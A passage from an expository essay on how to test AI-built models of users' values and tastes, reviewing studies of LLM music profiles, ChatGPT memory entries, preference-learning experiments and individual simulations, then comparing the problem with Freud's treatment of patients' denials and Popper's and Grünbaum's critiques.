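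Participants were less comfortable with inferences that surprised them. Those they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither. This is a problem for value models, which are most useful when they reveal something people hadn't noticed about themselves. If Ines's assistant correctly inferred that she resents her sister, she would probably be more uncomfortable than if it had repeated something she said. A designer who removed whatever made users uncomfortable would tend to keep the inferences that users already knew about.

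### Seventeen descriptions of musical taste

Facebook's categories were short labels, but language models can describe a person in whole paragraphs. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, tested such descriptions on 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer:

1. They took 15 of the tracks each person had played most, from each of four periods between 30 days and a year long.
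2. Three language models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a paragraph about the person's taste from each set of tracks, which made twelve profiles.
3. The researchers mixed these with five profiles of other people.
4. The person rated how well each of the seventeen matched their taste, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

People rated their own profiles higher than the borrowed ones. Sguerra and colleagues measured the difference by subtracting each person's median rating of the five borrowed profiles from each rating of a real one, so someone who rated every profile a 6 would score zero. Few products check their profiles this carefully, though any company with more than a handful of users could.

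The length of the listening period made no significant difference to the ratings, but the choice of language model did. One listener gave Gemini's profile a 7 and DeepSeek's and Llama's a 4 each. DeepSeek's profile left out the listener's music for sleep and relaxation, which Gemini's included. Llama's mentioned it but gave an instrumental cover of a Calvin Harris dance track as an example of calming music. All three models had worked from the same fifteen tracks, so the three-point gap can only reflect how they used the data or wrote it up.

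Llama's profiles did best overall. They often named artists, even though the researchers had told the models not to focus on names. One listener said they preferred profiles with artists they listened to. A familiar name makes a profile easy to recognise, as Ines's promotion would, without showing that the model has understood the listener's taste.

Listeners with broad tastes identified less with their profiles than specialists did, probably because fifteen tracks can't cover everything they like. Older listeners identified more with theirs, while a preference for popular music made no clear difference. Profiles with more rap got lower identification ratings whichever model wrote them, and profiles with more metal got higher ones. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breadth of taste and how much of each genre the person usually played.

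Sguerra and colleagues can't tell whether the track information or the models caused the problem with rap, and their sample of 64 employees at one music company is small and unusual. Rap listeners probably weren't just harsher about everything, because the analysis subtracts their ratings of borrowed profiles. But they may have expected more precision about a genre they knew well. Either way, the profiles suited some groups better than others, which the average rating doesn't show.

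The researchers also tested whether the profiles people liked were useful for recommending music. For each person, they mixed ten tracks the person had played with 1,000 they hadn't, and had a recommender rank them all using the profile. They counted how many of the ten reached the top ten. Higher ratings were weakly associated with better recommendations for profiles written by Gemini or Llama, but not for DeepSeek's. People who liked popular tracks got better recommendations than others but didn't rate their profiles any higher.

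One listener's complaint helps explain the mismatch. They loved Carioca funk and Afrobeat and were sad to find neither in their profiles. They rarely played either genre, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. The profiles also featured genres they didn't care about at all, because they had streamed a single track or artist a lot. A recommender will guess last year's plays better with the profile this listener rejected, but a profile that included Carioca funk would serve the listener better.

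### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

People usually play music because they like it, but they type things into a chatbot for many reasons. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what ChatGPT saved from its conversations with 80 users, who requested their histories under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries about 65 of these users.

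The researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that" and "forget", and found a request behind only 4% of the memory entries. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Fifty-two percent of the entries contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failing at big career decisions. Nearly three quarters of these psychological entries recorded desires, including preferences and goals, so ChatGPT's memory was already a rough model of what people wanted. Eleven percent of the psychological entries recorded beliefs, which include values.

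Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, not the share of entries that were true. That history included earlier memories, so a mistaken entry could score higher because it shared words with an earlier mistake. When the researchers compared entries only with what the user had typed in the same conversation, the figure was 63%.

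Word overlap can also miss a reversal of meaning. Suppose Ines types, "I don't want recognition to matter more than family," and the system saves, "User wants recognition to matter more than family." Six of the entry's eight words are in her message, so it scores 75%, well above the 63% average. Word overlap would miss the green cheese mistake in the same way.

In a better check, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One weak entry was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. That person probably likes Nirvana, but may have been making a playlist for a friend.

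Even a perfect score on this check wouldn't show that people accepted the entries, because nobody asked the 65 people whether the entries described them. An entry can follow from the conversation and still be false. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. People may also reject an entry that accurately paraphrases what they said. Someone who typed on a bad Sunday night that they wanted to work every weekend until they got a promotion might be appalled to find their assistant planning around it later.

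### From saved entries to a summary

ChatGPT's memory has changed considerably since it saved those entries. It began in April 2024 as a list of separate notes, the kind that Dash and colleagues studied. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new version, describes these notes as depending on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. That description seems inconsistent with the 96% of entries that nobody had asked for. The tech news site Thurrott (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that saved memories often became outdated and could contradict one another.

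In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that learns from many past chats, and the 2026 version relies on it much more heavily. The process also updates its memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Since the system no longer needs a cue to remember something, users have probably asked for an even smaller share of what it now remembers.

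Users can read a summary of these memories, correct details or dismiss them. Google began offering something similar for its Gemini chatbot in November 2026, though officially only to adults in the US who pay for an AI plan (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). A readable summary is an improvement on a long list of notes, and more people may read it.

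It also makes a user's "yes" harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the summary as showing the highlights, and Komando (2026), in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you*, warns that it may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial chatbots, similarly distinguishes visible memory from internal memory, which may stay hidden. If Ines agrees with every line of her summary, her agreement doesn't cover the memories it left out. And because the system keeps rewriting its memories, the description she approved in June may not be the one it uses in September. A company that wanted to rely on her approval would have to save the exact text she saw.

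OpenAI judges the new system by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. A system could do well on all three without its users agreeing that the summary describes them.

### When nobody corrects the profile

Most users never confirm or reject their profile, but their silence doesn't show that they agree with it, because many don't know they have one. *FORGETMENOT* lists seven popular chatbots with long-term memory and reports that all but one, Mistral's, turn it on by default. Some of the people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory lasted only as long as the conversation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption. People who believe it have no reason to look for a profile or correct it.

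Few figures exist on how many people look at their profiles. Facebook had let users see their categories since 2014 but didn't publish how many did, according to Courthouse News. In Pew's survey, only 12% of users said they already knew about the list, so at most that share had checked it. Many of the surveyed users did take an interest in what Facebook did with their data, since 61% had changed their privacy settings in the past year and 10% had downloaded everything Facebook had collected about them.

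Editing is even harder to count. The nearest figure for ChatGPT is that 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had asked it in the chat at least once to remember or forget something. We can't tell from this how many had read through their memories and fixed mistakes, because most people who ask a chatbot to remember something are adding a fact rather than correcting one, and the count leaves out deletions made on the settings page.

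A rough calculation suggests that a user leaving a profile entry unchanged is only weak evidence that the entry is correct. Suppose that 12% of users look at their profile, and that these users fix half of the wrong entries and mistakenly change 2% of the correct ones. The last two figures are invented, and 12% is a generous estimate. Users would then leave 94% of wrong entries and 99.8% of correct ones unchanged. If an entry had a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, that chance would rise to only 51.5% after the user left it unchanged. If every user looked, it would rise to 66%.

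A correction is far more informative. With the same numbers, users are 25 times as likely to change a wrong entry as a correct one, so about 96% of changed entries are wrong. This figure doesn't depend on how many people look, since those who never look change nothing, but it does depend on why people make changes. If those who look also delete a fifth of the correct entries because they don't want the company to have them, only about 70% of changed or deleted entries are wrong. Asking users separately whether an entry is accurate and whether the company may have it would avoid most of that drop.

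Sguerra and colleagues suggest using user-corrected profiles to improve the language models that write them. This is sensible because corrections are strong evidence, but the people who make them may not be typical. They know the profile exists, have found the page, and feel entitled to overrule it, unlike Warshaw's volunteers, who hesitated to edit profiles by an "expert" algorithm. A model that learned only from them could get better at describing confident users while its mistakes about everyone else went uncorrected. A profile can also affect people who never open it, since targeted advertisements alone can change how they see themselves.

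A company could avoid much of this by recording whether a user had seen each entry and drawing no conclusions from unseen ones. It could then show a random sample of users a few entries each, mixed with some from other people's profiles, and ask about them directly. The company would learn more about its profiles from a few hundred such answers than from millions of pages that nobody had opened.

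## Systems that test a value model by approval or by prediction

A company tests its value model by approval when it shows users a few profile entries and asks about them. To test by prediction instead, it could hide some of each user's choices from the system and check whether the model predicts them. Ines's assistant would pass the approval test if she agreed that recognition matters more to her than family, and the prediction test if it correctly guessed which dinner she would choose next. Most research projects have used only one of these tests, and the few that used both show that a person can prefer a model that predicts their choices less accurately.

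### Two models of who should get the food

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. It wanted an algorithm to help its staff decide who gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a separate model for each of 23 participants (staff, donors, volunteers and recipients) so that the models could vote on every donation.

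Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions. In each, they chose between two possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The learned model gives every factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors to score each recipient, and predicts that the person will pick the recipient with the higher score. The researchers adjusted the weights to fit the person's answers as closely as possible.

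In a later session, participants wrote a second model themselves by awarding points, for example more points for a poorer neighbourhood. They tried their rules on three to five pairs of recipients and changed whatever looked wrong. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned model.

Fifteen people stayed for the final comparison. They answered 50 new questions, then saw both models drawn as graphs in the same format and labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y". A researcher took them through every question where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

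Many of the ten who chose the learned model had trained it last, so it reflected their latest thinking. Others thought it balanced the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who chose their rules said the rules were better at weighing the factors that mattered to them and ignoring the rest. For instance, a learned model might have favoured larger organisations when the participant thought size shouldn't count.

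The new questions also showed how well each model predicted people's answers, where guessing would get about 50%:

| Participant | Learned model | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a shelter and food pantry | 90% | 76% |
| Staff member at 412 Food Rescue | 92% | 86% |
| Volunteer in her 60s | 56% | 80% |
| Volunteer in her 20s | 68% | 88% |
| Average of the 14 people with complete data | 83% | 78% |

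The learned model did better than the rules for ten of the 14, worse for three, and tied for one. It had an advantage because the new questions had the same format as the ones it had learned from. It probably did poorly for the older volunteer because her earlier answers were inconsistent. Her new answers must have been fairly consistent, since her rules predicted 80% of them, and the researchers noticed that learned models did badly when people said they had been applying their principles inconsistently.

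The learned model was more accurate for ten people, and ten people chose it, but the two groups differed. The shelter director chose his rules, although they predicted seven fewer of his 50 answers than the learned model did. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he trusted neither his answers to the paired questions nor a model built from them. He picked the worse model if the standard is prediction, but his choice makes sense if the standard is what he endorses on reflection, because the researchers had scored both models against the kind of answer he distrusted.

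Hiding the labels kept people from favouring a model just because they had written it. But both models came from the participant, so the choice shows only which one fitted better, and both could have fitted badly. A stranger's model would have been a demanding comparison, since every group of participants ranked distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in greater need. If a volunteer had happily accepted another volunteer's model, we would know that her approval of her own was weak evidence that it captured her particular values.

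### A card edited until its owner is satisfied

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) went further and let people rewrite what the system said about them. Their process, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects values that developers could use to train AI. It defines values as criteria people use to make choices that matter to them for more than practical reasons. If you're choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, checking that it's open is a practical matter, but looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.

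A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to an AI, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the AI should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for doing so. It then drafted a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

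These cards are much more specific than Schwartz's nineteen values. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" could become three cards: one about matching claims to the evidence, one about preventing misunderstandings, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

People could edit their card until it satisfied them, and 97% ended up with one that did. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. Participants also judged which values were wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. When participants saw their own value between a supposedly wiser one and a less wise one, 89% thought its position was fair.

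The 97% is a completion rate, so it shows that the chatbot could nearly always get someone to a card. But since people could keep editing, their approval of the final version is weak evidence of how well the chatbot had understood them. How much they changed the first draft would be better evidence. That doesn't matter if the aim is a statement its owner will stand by, because letting the owner fix it is a good way to get one. Still, participants reported coming away with a clearer idea of what was important to them. The interview may have helped them find words for a value they already held, or they may have adopted one the chatbot worded well.

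The researchers compared the approval figures for Moral Graph Elicitation with those for another process. They ran two online deliberations in which similar samples of people submitted short statements and voted on them, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant question. This is good evidence that people felt better represented by an interview than by a vote. It isn't evidence that their cards were correct, because nobody reported on a false card, so we don't know how often people would accept one.

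One part of the study came close to using decoys. Participants saw cards written for the request they had picked, mixed with cards written for the other two, and chose the ones they thought wise to apply to their own request. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but cards vague enough to suit any situation would produce the same result. Researchers could test which explanation is right by mixing each person's card with similar ones, such as the three about honesty, and asking which is theirs.

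### Statements inferred from an inbox

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) had people judge separate statements, because a single verdict on a whole model or process doesn't show which parts are right. Their system reads whatever someone does on a computer and writes short claims about them, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. For example, it wrote that one person was annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu and that another valued their privacy.

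Eighteen people let the system read their last 200 emails, then each marked 30 statements as accurate or not. Ten statements came from the full system and the rest from two simpler versions, neither of which could look up what it had already concluded about the person. Participants accepted 76% of the full system's statements and 73% and 74% of those from the simpler versions, which was not a significant difference. The full system's advantage became clear only when participants ranked the three versions' statements against each other. It won 62% of its comparisons, while the simpler versions won 46% and 42%.

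Shaikh and colleagues admit that an accurate statement is easy to produce, since a system can always say something obvious. Most people would probably agree, for example, that they value their privacy. Nobody judged statements drawn from another person's inbox, so we don't know how much of the 76% depended on reading the participant's own emails. The same participants gave the statements an average overall rating of 6.47 out of 7 for accuracy, though they had rejected about a quarter of them.

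The system's confidence could help with this problem if it showed which statements to doubt. Shaikh and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the system's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and what happened, where 1 means the person accepted the statement and 0 means they didn't:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

If the system gives a statement a confidence of 0.8, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the person accepts the statement and 0.8² = 0.64 if they reject it. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the simpler version that also gave confidences. People accepted every statement to which the system gave maximum confidence. Nearly all of its miscalibration was underconfidence, meaning that people accepted its less confident statements more often than its confidences predicted.

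That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that gave every statement the same confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18. In a second study, the system watched five people's screens for five days. They accepted 79% of the statements, and the Brier score was 0.28. Giving every statement a confidence of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. Shaikh and colleagues call the system calibrated in both studies, which overstates the second result. The system's caution may be sensible for an assistant that acts on its own inferences, but its confidence was a poor guide to what these five people would accept.

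The high-confidence statements also tended to be the least interesting. In the screen study, participants noticed that the system assigned higher confidence to plain facts, such as where someone worked, and they readily accepted these. One asked, "What's so special about this? It's just me." The uncomfortable insights in the email study often had lower confidence. Even if a system were always right about statements such as "Ines works in marketing," we would therefore learn very little about whether it ranks her values correctly.

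Some rejections were easy to verify. One system had inferred a participant's interests from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence. The participant could point to the email, so the rejection is about the strongest evidence possible against the system's statement.

### Marking predictions against people's own consistency

Testing a value model by prediction avoids asking people to judge a description of themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a language model information about each of 1,052 US adults and had it answer questions as that person. An AI had interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. Participants had also filled in surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

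The second round matters because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Suppose Ines answers ten questions, and two weeks later gives the same answer to eight of them. A system that has read her interview matches seven of her original answers. Its raw accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy relative to her own consistency is 7/8, or 87.5%. The score adjusts for her consistency because we shouldn't expect a system to agree with Ines much more often than she agrees with herself.

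An early version of the study became known for its 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a relative score of the same kind, and that simulations based only on demographic facts such as age and gender reached about 70%. A system can get a high relative score without any information about the person. If a program predicted that Ines would give the most common answer to every question and matched six of her answers, it would score 6/8, or 75%.

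Park and colleagues have since updated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and they now report raw accuracy next to people's own consistency. The table uses their results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The last two columns are calculated from the first:

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer | Relative to own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
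|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The "gap" is the distance between always giving the most common answer and matching a person's answers as consistently as the person matches their own. The share of this gap that a model closes is the better measure of what it has learned about an individual. A model given only demographic facts closes almost none of the gap, while one given the interview closes half, and one given both the interview and the survey answers closes two thirds.

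The researchers also ran a test much like a decoy, comparing each simulation with the answers the model gave when it knew nothing about the person. The demographic simulations matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. These simulations had therefore captured something about the individual, which we couldn't have concluded from the 73% alone.

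The way people spoke contributed little to the accuracy of the predictions. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. This is an advantage over tests of approval such as Yun and colleagues', in which people may have recognised their own writing style in an answer.

Most of these questions asked for opinions and facts, however. The simulations did much worse at predicting what people would do with money in five economic games, including one in which players decide how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Demographic simulations were off by 0.27, and guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21, so the simulations had room to improve.

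Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is involved. If they're right, a value model could predict Ines's answers to a questionnaire very well and still be wrong about which dinner she'll go to. A company therefore has to test its model on people's actual choices before claiming that it predicts them.

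### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Asking people the same questions twice shows how often they change their answers, but not whether they have a usual answer that they occasionally depart from. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions many more times. They asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients kept reappearing, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repetition hard to notice.

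In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, each of the six pairs appeared twice per session. Three pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer over 99% of the time. The other three divided the participants, who gave their usual answer to them 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, one patient would gain 25 years of life, while the other would gain 20 but had waited longer and would be able to work more. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

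Careless clicking doesn't explain this well. After every choice, participants saw which patient was about to get the kidney and could go back, but they did so less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail. Answers were less stable when those weights made the two patients almost equally deserving, so people seem to have changed their minds mostly when the decision was close.

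This limits how well any model can predict. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right only about 86% of the time on the hard pairs, though it could reach 99% on the easy ones. A system's score therefore depends heavily on how many easy questions the test contains. The food charity's questions described randomly generated recipients, so some of the choices must have been obvious.

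A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person's own earlier answers do. Suppose Ines faces the same clash between family and work many times and picks family 80% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. A model that always predicts "family" is right 80% of the time. Two of her own answers agree only if both are "family" (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are "work" (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), which makes 68%. Dividing 80 by 68 gives the model a relative score of 118%. Park and colleagues' 79.5% is a useful benchmark, but a system that found people's usual answers could beat it.

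Inconsistent answers also produce inconsistent models. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average. Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, though these were trained on all of each person's sessions, which should have made them more reliable. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from training on only 60 questions, since models of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules perfectly still agreed only 89% of the time. The remaining nine points or so probably reflect people changing their minds.

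A person's approval has a similar limit. Suppose people's verdicts on a description varied as much as their answers to the hard pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, which didn't ask anyone to approve a model. Even someone who normally judged every description correctly would then give the wrong verdict 14% of the time. If the description had a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, a yes would raise that chance to 86% and a no would lower it to 14%. Real people judge less accurately than that, so their answers would be weaker evidence.

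Ines's assistant most needs a value model for close decisions. It can easily guess that she'd rather see her sister than reply to a newsletter. If recognition and family matter about equally to her, she may call the summary right on Monday and wrong on Thursday, and choose a different dinner each time. A model that ranked one clearly above the other would then be wrong. The assistant could discover this by asking her several times, a few days apart, but not from a single approval or a single prediction.

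### Habits people disown and wording they like

A model can predict someone's choices accurately by copying habits they would like to lose. A model trained on the food charity's records of who received each donation might have predicted the next decision well. But 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, often because staff chose what was convenient or thought of organisations they had helped recently. The charity wanted an algorithm partly to correct this imbalance, which a model that accurately predicted staff decisions would have continued.

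When people are asked which model they endorse, they don't always choose the more idealistic one. The staff member in the table above found that the paired questions made her think about daily problems such as travel time, while writing rules led her to give more weight to poverty and income. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond her operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The learned models predicted both her and the shelter director better than their rules did, but the two made opposite choices, so the researchers couldn't have used accuracy to tell which model either person would stand by.

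Approval has a different weakness: it rewards appealing wording. In Shaikh and colleagues' screen study, participants marked several unflattering statements as correct, including one about struggling to fix bugs and one about being unhappy at work. One participant found such statements judgmental, while another felt "so validated" by a statement about the stress of unread messages. A third would have hidden any statement about their abilities, "Even if they were true!"

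A company that adjusted its system to win approval could learn to replace "You struggle to fix bugs" with "You don't give up on difficult bugs". More people would probably accept the second version, but the system's model of them would be no more accurate. Rewording is less likely to improve predictions, because a kinder description of someone doesn't change which dinner the model predicts they will choose. If approval rises after a rewrite and the predictions stay the same, the company has probably improved the wording and not the model.

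It helps to run both tests on the same people. *WeBuildAI* did this with 14 people, and Yun and colleagues compared a chatbot's ratings with people's own before asking 20 of them to choose between charts. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies. One model learned only from each person's choices, while a second also used feedback the person gave in their own words.

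The researchers tested the models' predictions by leaving out one choice at a time, and the model with feedback was more accurate. Participants also compared the two models' profiles of them, each listing the five qualities that counted most in an option's favour and the five that counted most against it. Finally, they rated both models' predictions for pairs of options on which the models disagreed and one was confident. These pairs suit the comparison because a pair on which the models agree can't show which is better.

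With hundreds of people, this design can show whether those who prefer a profile are also the ones whose choices its model predicts better. If they aren't, approval and prediction measure different things, and a company can't substitute one for the other. Adding feedback in people's own words complicates the comparison a little, because someone who has just written that loyalty matters may prefer whichever profile mentions it.

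The last step also mixes the tests of approval and prediction, because people rated the predictions and might have accepted one that merely sounded reasonable. Recording each person's choice before revealing the prediction would be a cleaner test.

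## When a "no" is read as resistance: psychoanalysis and the authority of the person

A company whose model predicts Ines's choices well can always explain away her objections by deciding that she is in denial. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, explained many of his patients' objections this way. In 1900 he treated an eighteen-year-old he called Dora, who left after eleven weeks. He told her that she was in love with a married family friend whose advances she had complained about. She said she wasn't, but Freud took such denials as a sign of repression, which keeps an unwelcome thought out of awareness. *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (2011), a commentary on his later work, quotes his claim from the Dora case that an unconscious "no" doesn't exist.

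### "Heads I win, tails you lose"

In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Freud answers a scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". The accusation was that analysts take a patient's agreement as confirmation and disagreement as resistance, so they are right either way.

The analyst offers the patient a "construction", an account of a forgotten piece of early life pieced together from dreams, stray associations and behaviour. In Freud's example, the patient thought of their mother as theirs alone until another baby arrived and disappointed them. *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* points out that we can't tell whether this patient is a man or a woman. Many eldest children could accept the story, much as Forer's students accepted their sketch.

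Freud replies that he takes neither answer at face value. A plain "yes" may mean the patient recognises the truth, but it may also mean nothing, or conveniently keep something else hidden. A plain "no" is occasionally legitimate disagreement. More often, he thinks, it expresses resistance, whether to the construction or to something else in the treatment. The patient may also be objecting to what the construction leaves out. Freud concludes that a "no" is compatible with a correct construction but isn't evidence for one.

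If "yes" and "no" were the only possible reactions, counting both as support would be a mistake in arithmetic. The chance that a description is correct before the answer must equal the average of the chances after each answer, weighted by how often people give it:

P(correct) = P(yes) × P(correct after yes) + P(no) × P(correct after no)

If one answer raises the chance, the other has to lower it. With the agreeable users imagined earlier, a frequent yes raised the chance slightly and a rare no lowered it much more, so the average stayed at the original 50%.

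Freud can answer this objection, though, because he describes a third reaction. He says that a wrong construction usually leaves the patient untouched, and the patient says neither "yes" nor "no". Suppose that out of 100 patients who hear a correct construction, 45 say yes, 45 say no and 10 don't react. Out of 100 who hear a wrong one, 20 say yes, 20 say no and 60 don't react. Either answer would then raise the chance that the construction is correct from 50% to 69%, and only indifference would lower it, to 14%.

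These numbers are invented, and the assumption behind them is doubtful. People often react strongly to false descriptions of themselves. Someone wrongly accused of stealing will usually object, and P1 laughed at the idea that his kebab showed how little he cared about wealth. If wrong constructions provoke more denials than correct ones do, a denial counts against the construction after all.

### New memories, slips and getting worse

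Freud trusted what patients did after answering more than the answer itself. He valued a "yes" only if the patient immediately produced new memories that completed and extended the construction. He also trusted several less direct signs.

Freud translated the remark "I've never thought of that" as "Yes, you're right this time" about the unconscious. But if Ines's assistant told her that she longed to be a judge, she might say the same because she had never longed to be one.

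Freud could also take a denial as confirmation if the patient made a slip of the tongue. When he suggested that one patient thought a fee was too high, the patient meant to reply that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings", a smaller sum. But Freud doesn't report how many patients denied a suggestion without a slip, or made slips that contradicted it.

Freud thought that patients with a strong sense of guilt or need to suffer got worse after hearing a correct construction and didn't change after hearing a wrong one. On this view, a lack of change at least counts against the analyst. But an accusation can upset a guilt-ridden person whether or not it's true.

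New memories are the most useful of these signs because other people can sometimes check them. Suppose Ines accepts her summary and then remembers leaving her sister's wedding early to phone her boss. Her sister may remember that too. But Freud gives a reason for caution when he borrows *Hamlet*'s line about catching "a carp of truth" with a "bait of falsehood". If a wrong construction can bring out a true memory, the memory doesn't prove that the construction was right.

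The treatment may also have produced some of the memories. Freud describes patients who, after hearing a construction, recalled faces, rooms and furniture with unnatural clarity but didn't recall the event itself. He thought a repressed memory was pushing its way up and getting diverted. The patients could equally have been imagining the scene he had just described.

Patients often recovered no memory. In those cases, Freud says, a properly conducted analysis gives the patient an "assured conviction" that the construction is true, which helps just as much as recovering the memory would. Even if it does help, the analyst can't cite that conviction as independent support for the construction, because the analyst partly produced it.

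### Popper on denials, Grünbaum on confirmations

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the problem with such theories was that they could easily explain everything. Popper (1957) recalls that the psychologist Alfred Adler, a former colleague of Freud's, attributed a child's case to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed it was now "thousand-and-one-fold".

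In Popper's other example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of an unacceptable impulse into something admirable. Popper concluded that Freud's theory wasn't scientific, because no behaviour seemed able to refute it. He contrasted it with Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight, which observation could have refuted.

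A value model can have the same fault. Its designers might say that Ines chose the work dinner because she wanted recognition, and that she chose her sister's dinner because she wanted recognition as a good sister. Then neither choice could count against the model, nor could her denial that she wanted recognition.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum criticised Freud's evidence more severely than Popper did, but rejected this objection. According to Von Eckardt's *Adolf Grünbaum* (1983), he replied that both kinds of men exist, so a good psychological theory should be able to explain both. Explaining both would be cheating only if Freudians could assume repression or sublimation without separate evidence. Freud had also given up theories when the facts went against them. In 1897, for instance, he abandoned the idea that actual sexual abuse in childhood caused hysteria in adults.

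Grünbaum's own objection was that analysts influence what their patients produce. He argued that suggestion contaminates free associations, memories of early life, and patients' agreement with interpretations they had first resisted. *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (Grünbaum, 1986), which summarises his 1984 book, calls such data artifacts of the analyst's "self-fulfilling expectations". This is a serious problem for Freud's 1937 defence, which discounts a patient's plain answer and relies instead on evidence that the analyst may have influenced just as much.

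In 1937 Freud called the danger of leading patients astray through suggestion enormously exaggerated, and said he had never done so. He had given a better argument in 1917. He admitted that a doctor can easily convert a patient to a false theory, but argued that this affects only the patient's intelligence, not the illness. The patient recovers only if the doctor's ideas "tally with what is real in him", so successful treatment would show that the interpretations had been correct.

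Grünbaum admired this argument, but it fails if patients can recover without the correct insight. He cited evidence that some recover with no treatment and others with rival treatments. A value-model company would make the same mistake if it took users' satisfaction as proof that its descriptions were true. If Ines feels better after reading that she is ambitious, it may be because the description flatters her, or because someone has finally paid attention to her.

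In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum described a patient's supposed insight as "conversion to the therapist's interpretation". He drew on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often explain their own behaviour with theories from their culture while believing they are observing its causes. In one experiment, people watched a teacher with a European accent behave warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version liked him less and found his accent and appearance irritating, but many insisted that these had caused their dislike. The critic Edward Rothstein replied that nobody can act warm and then cold without changing his manner and speech, so the viewers may have been right.

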